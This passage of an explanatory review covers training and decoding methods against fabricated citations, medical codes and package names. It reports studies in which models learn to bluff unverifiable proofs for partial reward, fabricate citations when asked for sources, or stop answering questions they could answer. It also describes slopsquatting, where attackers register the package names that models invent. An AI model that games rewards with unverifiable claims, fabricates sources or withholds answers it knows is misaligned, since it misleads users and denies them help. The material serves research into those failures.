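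| Model | Maths: right | Maths: ranking | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.1% | 71.5% | 6.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 90.2% | 5.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 69.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 70.6% | 43.8% | 83.8% |

On mathematics, the small model became better at detecting its own errors than the much larger commercial models of 2025. It also solved slightly more problems than a version trained only to give correct answers (36.1%). Its ability to detect errors partly carried over to factual questions, which it was not trained on. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge.

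The SimpleQA result is less reassuring about made-up names than the ranking suggests. If the program had withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%, its decision to answer or abstain would have been correct on 54.0% of the questions. Withholding every answer would have been correct on 94.2%, since the model knew only 5.8% of the answers. With the 50% cutoff, at least 40% of the responses would still have been wrong answers that the model rated at 50% or more. To get honest confidence about references, a trainer probably has to train the model on references.

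Wu and colleagues also had the model state a confidence for each step of a solution, which is closer to what is needed for a reference list. They knew only whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the confidences into one figure. Multiplying them hid overconfidence, because ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead pushed the model to give its weakest step a low figure and ranked right and wrong steps better (78.8%, compared with 74.1% for multiplication). A lookup can label each reference separately, so a trainer wouldn't need to combine confidences to find the fabricated ones.

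### Paying for a claim that nobody can check

Bottman and Oblomkov studied the effect of rewarding a model for statements that the verifier can't confirm. Their main task was a set of logic puzzles, each with facts, rules and a goal. The model had to say whether the goal follows from the facts. If it said yes, it had to give a proof, and if it said no, it had to list everything that does follow.

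Suppose the trainer wants to give partial credit, b points, to a model that correctly answers yes but makes a mistake in the proof. The checker can detect only that the proof is invalid. It can't distinguish a case where the goal follows and the model made a mistake from one where the goal doesn't follow and the model made up a proof, so it must give b points in both.

On a puzzle where the right answer is no, the bluff therefore earns b points every time. An honest "no" earns r points if the accompanying list is valid, which happens with probability p. In any group that contains both, GRPO favours the bluff on average if b is greater than p × r. For example, if honest attempts succeed 70% of the time and earn 1 point when they do, the threshold is 0.7, so GRPO favours a bluff that earns 0.8 points but not one that earns 0.6.

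Bottman and Oblomkov tested this comparison in seven settings, including two models that looked for bugs in programs. No run ended in near-total bluffing when p × r was greater than b at the start. When it was slightly smaller, the outcome depended on whether training with the checker made honest attempts successful enough before bluffing took over. In four runs with the checker that started at 95% of the break-even point, the share of honest answers first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. As a control, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, but equally often at the start. Better attempts then earned no extra reward, and all nine such runs that started below break-even ended in bluffing.

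The simplest remedy was to reward only valid proofs and valid lists, not unproven claims. With this reward, the models gave the honest verdict on 90% to 99.5% of these puzzles throughout training.

The same choice comes up with references. When a lookup finds nothing, the reference may be an invented paper or a real book that the index leaves out. If a trainer gives partial credit for unresolved references so that real books earn something, invented papers earn the same. By Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison, a model that finds a verifiable reference 30% of the time would then score higher by giving unverifiable ones if they earn more than 0.3 points. Giving no credit for unverifiable references avoids this, but the model then has no incentive to cite the real book either.

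### When silence takes over

"I don't know" is also a claim that no program can check, because a model can output it for questions it could answer. The most common objection to abstention credit is that models will abstain too often, and the same calculation shows when to expect this. Adding λ to every value in the three-level reward changes nothing for GRPO, but it makes the comparison easier to see. Abstaining then always gives a reward of λ, and answering gives 1 + λ with probability p and 0 otherwise. Abstaining has the higher expected reward if λ is greater than p/(1 − p).

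Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on school mathematics with a small Qwen model whose answers were right 70.1% of the time, which puts the limit at about 2.3. By the same formula, their harsher setting corresponds to a penalty of about 9, which should make the model answer only when it is more than 90% sure. In both runs with this setting, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. A model that gets 70% of school problems right is presumably more than 90% sure of many of them, but it stopped answering those too. In the only run with a penalty of about 3, slightly above the limit, the model kept answering, perhaps because its accuracy rose during training.

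These limits are low for tasks that involve recalling names. A model that gets 30% of references right has a limit of 0.43, well below the penalty of 1 in the plain three-level reward. But a penalty above the limit doesn't always make a model go silent. Before training, about 41% of the answers the Llama model gave in the *TruthRL* experiments were right, so its limit was about 0.7. After Wei and colleagues trained it with a penalty of 1, it still answered 63% of the questions. The limit is based on average accuracy across all questions, but this model learned to answer some and skip others. Whether a model goes silent therefore seems to depend on whether it learns to tell its good answers from its bad ones before it stops answering.

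Starting with a milder reward may give the model time to become more accurate. In their harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward that favoured honest attempts, then switched to a harsher one. The model finished with 78% to 82% honest answers in three runs, compared with 20% to 47% for a model trained on the harsher reward from the start. A similar approach to abstention would start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it once accuracy has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this, and all their models had fewer than 4 billion parameters.

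They also found that a collapsed model still encoded the distinction that its outputs no longer showed. A simple classifier that they had fitted to the model's internal activations before training still ranked puzzles with different answers correctly 92% to 99% of the time after the collapse. If the same holds for abstention, a model that has stopped answering may still encode which questions it could answer, and a better reward might restore those answers.

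### Whether incentives cause made-up citations

The case for giving credit for abstention assumes that rewards taught models to make things up. Naboulsi tested this assumption for citations, and registered the predictions and most of the analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered American federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known works, 100 concerned real but rarely cited works, and 100 had no correct citation because the work they asked about did not exist. Twelve models answered every question under four prompts. The models came from three families, with the raw model and versions from three later stages of training in each.

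The comparison between well-known and obscure works was the main test of the incentive explanation. Naboulsi reasoned that the incentive to invent a citation is strongest when a real one exists but the model is unlikely to recall it. If training rewards answers that look sourced, fabrication should rise most steeply on the obscure works.

On obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the raw models to 56.7% in the final versions. But it rose about as fast on well-known works, so the predicted difference did not appear. With only twelve models, the test had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi later added three models, which raised this chance to 83%. The share on obscure works then rose from 8.1% to 44.8%, if anything slightly less steeply than on well-known works.

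The prompts made a larger difference. One was neutral, and another asked for at least two academic citations:

| Twelve models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 points in the trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in the raw ones, a gap of 47.8 points. With fifteen models, the gap was 41.5 points. The drop in the raw models is weak evidence of honesty, because they mostly stopped citing anything when asked. The fourth raw model, Qwen2.5-72B, did cite, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a trained model's.

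Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also used a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of these answers, 28 percentage points less often than when the prompt asked for citations. The difference is 12.6 points under the original analysis plan, which depended on a database lookup that later proved unreliable. Under both analyses, asking for sources increased fabrication beyond the effect of answer length.

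These results fit the incentive explanation, but, as Naboulsi acknowledges, they would look the same if the trained models were simply obeying requests for sources. The timing also counts against blaming reinforcement learning, because most of the increase had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when no reward compares a guess with an abstention. The odds of a fabricated citation were 10 times those of the raw model after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times after the later stages.

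Naboulsi found that a simple program that looked only at surface features, such as the number and format of citations, rated answers from the final version of a model above those from the raw version in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6%, close to chance. So a reward model that counts sources without checking them would favour models that cite more, whether or not the sources exist. This doesn't show that any developer's reward model works that way.

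The absolute rates are uncertain because a language model with web search judged which citations were fabricated. In a sample that Naboulsi checked by hand, the model had found 78% of the fabricated citations, and 20% of the citations it flagged were real. The large differences between prompts are more reliable than any single percentage.

Abstention credit can work even if the premise is wrong. Wei and colleagues' models made far fewer wrong statements once abstaining earned more reward than guessing, and that result doesn't depend on where the habit of guessing came from. But if much of the fabrication comes from following instructions, a trainer also has to include prompts that demand sources, because neutrally worded questions would not teach the model to decline such requests when it has no sources.

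### Adding an existence penalty

The three-level reward gives −1 for both an invented name and a real but wrong one. A model that has narrowed a finding down to 20 valid codes averages −0.9 by picking one of them and −1 by inventing a code. Abstaining scores higher than either, so the difference matters only when the model is wrongly confident or the task forces it to answer. In those cases, an invented package name that an attacker can register is worse than a real package that does the wrong job, but the reward penalizes both equally.

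A trainer who has a reliable list can add an existence penalty, for instance by giving −2 for a fabricated name and leaving the other values unchanged. Answering then pays on average if

p(correct) > p(real but wrong) + 2 × p(fabricated)

In the earlier reward with only an existence penalty, a real but wrong answer earned as much as an abstention, so a model could escape the penalty by naming something famous. Here that costs a point. The table shows the advantages in two groups of four rollouts:

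| Rollout | Three levels | With existence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *One rollout correct* | | |
| Correct | +1.51 | +1.34 |
| Abstention | +0.30 | +0.45 |
| Real but wrong | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| Fabricated | −0.90 | −1.34 |
| *No rollout correct* | | |
| Abstention | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Real but wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Fabricated (two rollouts) | −0.58 each | −0.90 each |

With the existence penalty, the real but wrong answer in the second group has a positive advantage because two fabrications lower the group's average below −1. The same side effect occurred when the existence penalty was used alone, but it should now be temporary. As the model stops inventing names, groups on such questions contain only abstentions and real but wrong answers, and the update makes the wrong answers less likely.

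The existence penalty also makes answering riskier, so it increases the danger of silence. A trainer can offset this by giving abstentions a small negative reward a. With a penalty of λ for any wrong answer, the model should then answer if

p > (λ + a)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1 and a = −0.5, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. The lower threshold suits hospital coding, where a human coder has to spend time on every empty field. If fabricated codes score −2, as in the example, the same value of a would let the model propose a code that is fairly likely to be right and almost certain to exist.

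Supporting references usually have no gold answer, so the reward has to rely on the lookup instead. A natural design gives 1 for each reference that the lookup finds, 0 for leaving one out and −λ for each one that fails. Goyal's reward averaged over the list and differed mainly in giving −1 to an answer without references. If that answer had earned 0 and each failed reference had still earned −2, citing would have scored better than not citing only when more than two thirds of the references passed. At most 23.3% of the 8B model's references passed, so it would have scored best by giving none on most questions, and readers would have lost the few real ones.

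## Blocking nonexistent names while the model writes

Supporters of the fifth view think developers should enforce a complete list of valid names rather than teach it to the model. A program with that list can stop the model from writing any other name, so nobody has to design a penalty. The idea suits software packages best, because their registries are public and complete and an invented package name can do direct harm.

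### Invented packages since 2024

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large count of package names invented by language models. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code for programming tasks, half taken from Stack Overflow and half written by a language model from package descriptions. They collected package names from install commands and by asking each model which packages its code and the original task required. They then looked up the names in the Python Package Index (PyPI) and npm, the JavaScript registry.

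Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were in neither register's list for the relevant language, and these included 205,474 distinct names. Commercial models averaged 5.2%, and open models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registers that November. The share of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. It was 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model. The leading open models have therefore caught up with closed ones, but the best rate is about the same as in 2024.

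The comparison over time is rough. Churilov took names from install commands and import lines rather than asking the models for them. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. An earlier version of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as invented names because the import name differed from the package name. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth.

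Many invented names recur, which makes them useful to an attacker. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten repetitions and 39% in none. Only one of the 16 models produced any given name in 81% of cases, counting each distinct name once. But Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

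### How PackMonitor works

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a program that prevents a model from writing an unlisted package name in an install command. It needs no extra training and works in five steps:

1. Before the model runs, the program turns the 706,618 names on PyPI into a map of permitted spellings. Each letter leads to a new position on the map, and only listed names have a complete path.
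2. While the model writes, a parser separates prose from code and watches for the words "pip install" in the code.
3. When a package name is due, the program compares every token the model could write next with the map. A token often contains several letters, so the program follows all of them.
4. It gives a probability of zero to each token that leaves the map. It allows a space or a line break only if the letters so far form a complete listed name.
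5. At the end of the line, the program stops intervening.

Suppose the model has written "pip install requests" and gives a made-up ending a 70% chance, the ending "-cache" 20% and a line break 10%. Both requests and requests-cache are on the list. The program removes the made-up ending and scales up the other two, so "-cache" now has a 67% chance and the line break 33%.

Building the map takes about 4.4 seconds, but the program can store it and load it in less than a tenth of a second. With a stored map, the five models that Liu and colleagues tested took 7% to 28% longer to answer, an increase of at most 0.6 seconds. Rebuilding the map each time made answers take about three to six times as long as without PackMonitor.

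The main test used HFuzzer, which uses a second model to write tasks designed to provoke invented packages. The table shows the share of recommended packages that didn't exist. Retrieval means a search adds real package names to the prompt, and self-correction means the model checks its answer and rewrites it.

| Model | Unaided | Retrieval | Self-correction | Both | PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
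| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% | 0% |

Models fine-tuned on answers without invented packages also continued to invent some. On the 2024 prompts, fine-tuning cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% and CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 10.3%. It also made them worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, DeepSeek-Coder's score fell by 26 percentage points in Spracklen and colleagues' test and by 27 in Liu and colleagues' figures. The two papers report different losses for CodeLlama, 3 and 14 points. PackMonitor left the HumanEval scores of all five models unchanged, as expected, since it intervenes only in install commands.

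The zeros in the table are also unsurprising, because the test used the same list that PackMonitor enforces. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the permitted packages suited the tasks. PackMonitor also checks only install commands, which appeared in about 7% of outputs in the 2024 study. If the model recommends a package in a sentence, PackMonitor does not check the name, and the user may then type the install command by hand.

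### What the model writes instead

The strongest objection to blocking is that a model that hasn't learned the right name will write a wrong one that exists. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that starts to write google-protobuf, which isn't on PyPI, instead of the right name, protobuf. Many listed packages begin with "google-", so the program allows that prefix, and the model can then no longer write protobuf. It has to finish with the name of another package that starts the same way.

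The block also hides gaps in the model's knowledge, and an install command leaves no room for the model to say it doesn't know. In the example with requests, the model put 70% of its probability on a name that doesn't exist, but the user sees only a command with a real package. A developer could record how much probability the block removes and warn the user when it is high. That might be a useful signal, though Liu and colleagues did not test it.

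So many packages are registered that an invented name is usually close to a real one. Of the 104 names that all five newer models invented, 54 differ from a registered package by a single character. The package with the similar name may do a different job or be malicious, since attackers have long registered misspellings of popular packages. In the 2024 study, however, nearly half of the invented Python names differed from every real name by at least six characters, so a model blocked from writing an invented name may also choose an unrelated package.

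For packages, a real but wrong name is often the smaller problem, because the code fails and the programmer notices. Medical codes are a harder case because SNOMED CT numbers don't describe the condition, so a block that completes a half-invented number can produce the code of an arbitrary disease. That code passes every lookup, whereas the check digit would probably have exposed the invented number. The nearest evidence is Born and colleagues' test, in which GPT-5.2 had to choose from short lists of candidates and stopped inventing codes but became far less accurate. A block would allow the whole code table, so it might reduce accuracy less.

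### Quotations and search results

A program can also restrict a model to text it has been given. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) did this in GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that answers questions using pages from Google Search. The model writes an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from it in a fixed format. Inside the quotation, the program allows only text that appears word for word on the page. Without this restriction, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training on examples.

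Even an exact quotation may not support the answer, and the restriction can't prevent this. Menick and colleagues therefore had people compare answers and judge whether each was plausible and supported by its quotation. They trained a reward model on these judgments and used it for reinforcement learning. People rated 80% of GopherCite's answers to factual questions as both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that asked for an explanation. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward model scores. Menick and colleagues warn that a supported answer can still be false, because the source may be wrong or the quotation misleading.

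No register of publications is complete enough to use the way PackMonitor uses PyPI, but a system can limit the model to papers that a search has found. *ATTRICITE* trains Qwen3-4B this way, with an all-or-nothing reward for finding the paper that a removed citation referred to. The model can take up to five actions, such as searching the scholarly index Semantic Scholar, reading a paper or selecting one. It can select only papers that a search has returned, so every answer has a record in the index.

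The training used only 350 passages from computer science papers published in 2024, with eight rollouts for each passage. On 299 passages from 2025, the results were:

| Model | Search found the cited paper | Model chose it when found | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 58.6% | 84.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 68.1% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9% | 89.8% | 63.7% |

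Most of the gain came from better searches. The improvement carried over to biomedical papers, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. A variant of the reward added 0.1 points whenever a search found the cited paper, even if the model then chose another. With this variant, the model trained on the same 350 passages reached only 52.0%. The two rewards gave similar results with 1,000 training passages, so it is unclear whether the extra points do harm.

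Although the trained model could not invent a paper, it failed to give the cited one in about 40% of cases. Some of these were real errors, such as choosing the original FlashAttention paper when the author had cited FlashAttention-2. Others may have been acceptable, since reviewers who read 100 of the passages found 15 where another source would plausibly have fitted. The test was easier than ordinary literature search because it included only passages whose cited paper a simple search could find.

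The model cannot report that it found no suitable paper. If it runs out of actions without choosing a paper, it earns 0, the same as for a wrong choice, so this reward favours guessing, as other gold-only rewards do.

### What training adds, and what blocking adds

A block takes effect immediately, whatever the model has learned, and rules out invented names wherever it applies, while training only makes them less likely. Developers can also update the list without retraining the model. But they need access to next-token probabilities, so someone who uses a commercial model through a chat window can't add a block.

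The list has to stay current, because the model can't write a name that is missing from it. If a user asks for a package released yesterday, or for their employer's private package, the model will have to write something else even though the right name is in the prompt. A model trained with an existence penalty instead of a block can still copy that name. Liu and colleagues suggest refreshing the list regularly and adding private packages by hand.

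Only training can change which real name the model chooses or teach it to say that it doesn't know. Training can also affect free prose, which a program can't restrict in this way. For example, a model might write that "a trial in Lyon found no benefit" when no such trial took place. The sentence contains no title or identifier to look up, and every word in it is allowed.

If a trainer blocks nonexistent names during reinforcement learning, no rollout will contain one, so a penalty for inventing names will never apply. The model's tendency to invent names may then remain after training and reappear when someone runs the model without the block. It is probably better to train without the block and add it at deployment.

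In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) propose more targeted training. They look up the packages in a model's own answers, then raise the probability of tokens in listed names and lower that of tokens in unlisted ones, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before. They also keep rewriting the prompts that led to invented packages, so that the model doesn't just learn to avoid a fixed set of names. They report 88% fewer invented packages with similar scores on coding benchmarks, a much better trade-off than that of the earlier fine-tuning. The remaining 12% would still be a reason to block unlisted names in install commands.

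### When an attacker registers the name

Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. An attacker can ask several models programming questions, collect the package names they invent, and upload malicious code under one of those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Once the package is uploaded, a block that checks names against the live registry allows it. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of the 2026 study costs about $1,160 in fees to model providers.

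Spracklen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the security researcher Lanyado published a package under a name that models had invented. People downloaded it, and it became a dependency of other software.

In Churilov's study, 25 of 2,282 names that the five newer models invented in April 2026 had been registered by early November. One was an npm package containing malware, which npm has since removed. Another was an empty package, and a third was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or to developers who happened to choose the same name.

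The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study and that the registers had already dealt with. The register records don't show whether the attackers got any of these names from a language model, or whether anybody installed the malware because a model recommended it. Attackers have therefore been documented registering names that models invent, but these figures can't show how much damage this has done.

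Churilov accidentally tested whether publishing a list of invented names helps attackers. The list of names shared by all five models became public by mistake on April 30, and about 1% of those names were registered in the following six months, the same share as among names that stayed private. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Checks beyond presence in the index

A program can ask more about a package than whether it exists:

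| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Was the package on the register before a fixed date? | Names that attackers registered later | Malware that was already there |
| Does a public database list it as malicious? | Known malware | Malware that nobody has reported |
| Is it old and widely used? | Most new malicious packages | Attackers who have taken over a popular package |
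| Does it supply the module that the code imports? | Many real but unsuitable packages | Malicious packages that include a module of that name |

Checking names against a copy of the registers from before April 2026 would have ruled out all 25 later registrations. But an old copy can also contain malicious packages that the registers have since removed, so it needs the second check as well. On the live npm register, a simple lookup may still find the name of removed malware, because npm sometimes leaves a harmless placeholder under that name. In Churilov's data, 13 of the names that models suggested were such placeholders.

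Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of popular packages more effective than a full register, but call it a blunt method that needs constant updating. It would also exclude new and specialized packages that a programmer may need. A trainer could allow for this by giving such packages a reward of 0 and penalizing only names that don't exist or that have a malware record. For a coding agent that installs packages by itself, it is safer to require a person's approval for anything new or obscure.

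Package registries can help by refusing certain names. PyPI already prohibits some, and its security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the Python names on the original list open to registration. On npm, organizations can own a prefix that outsiders can't publish under. Four of the 104 shared names have such a prefix, so attackers can't use them even though all five models invent them.
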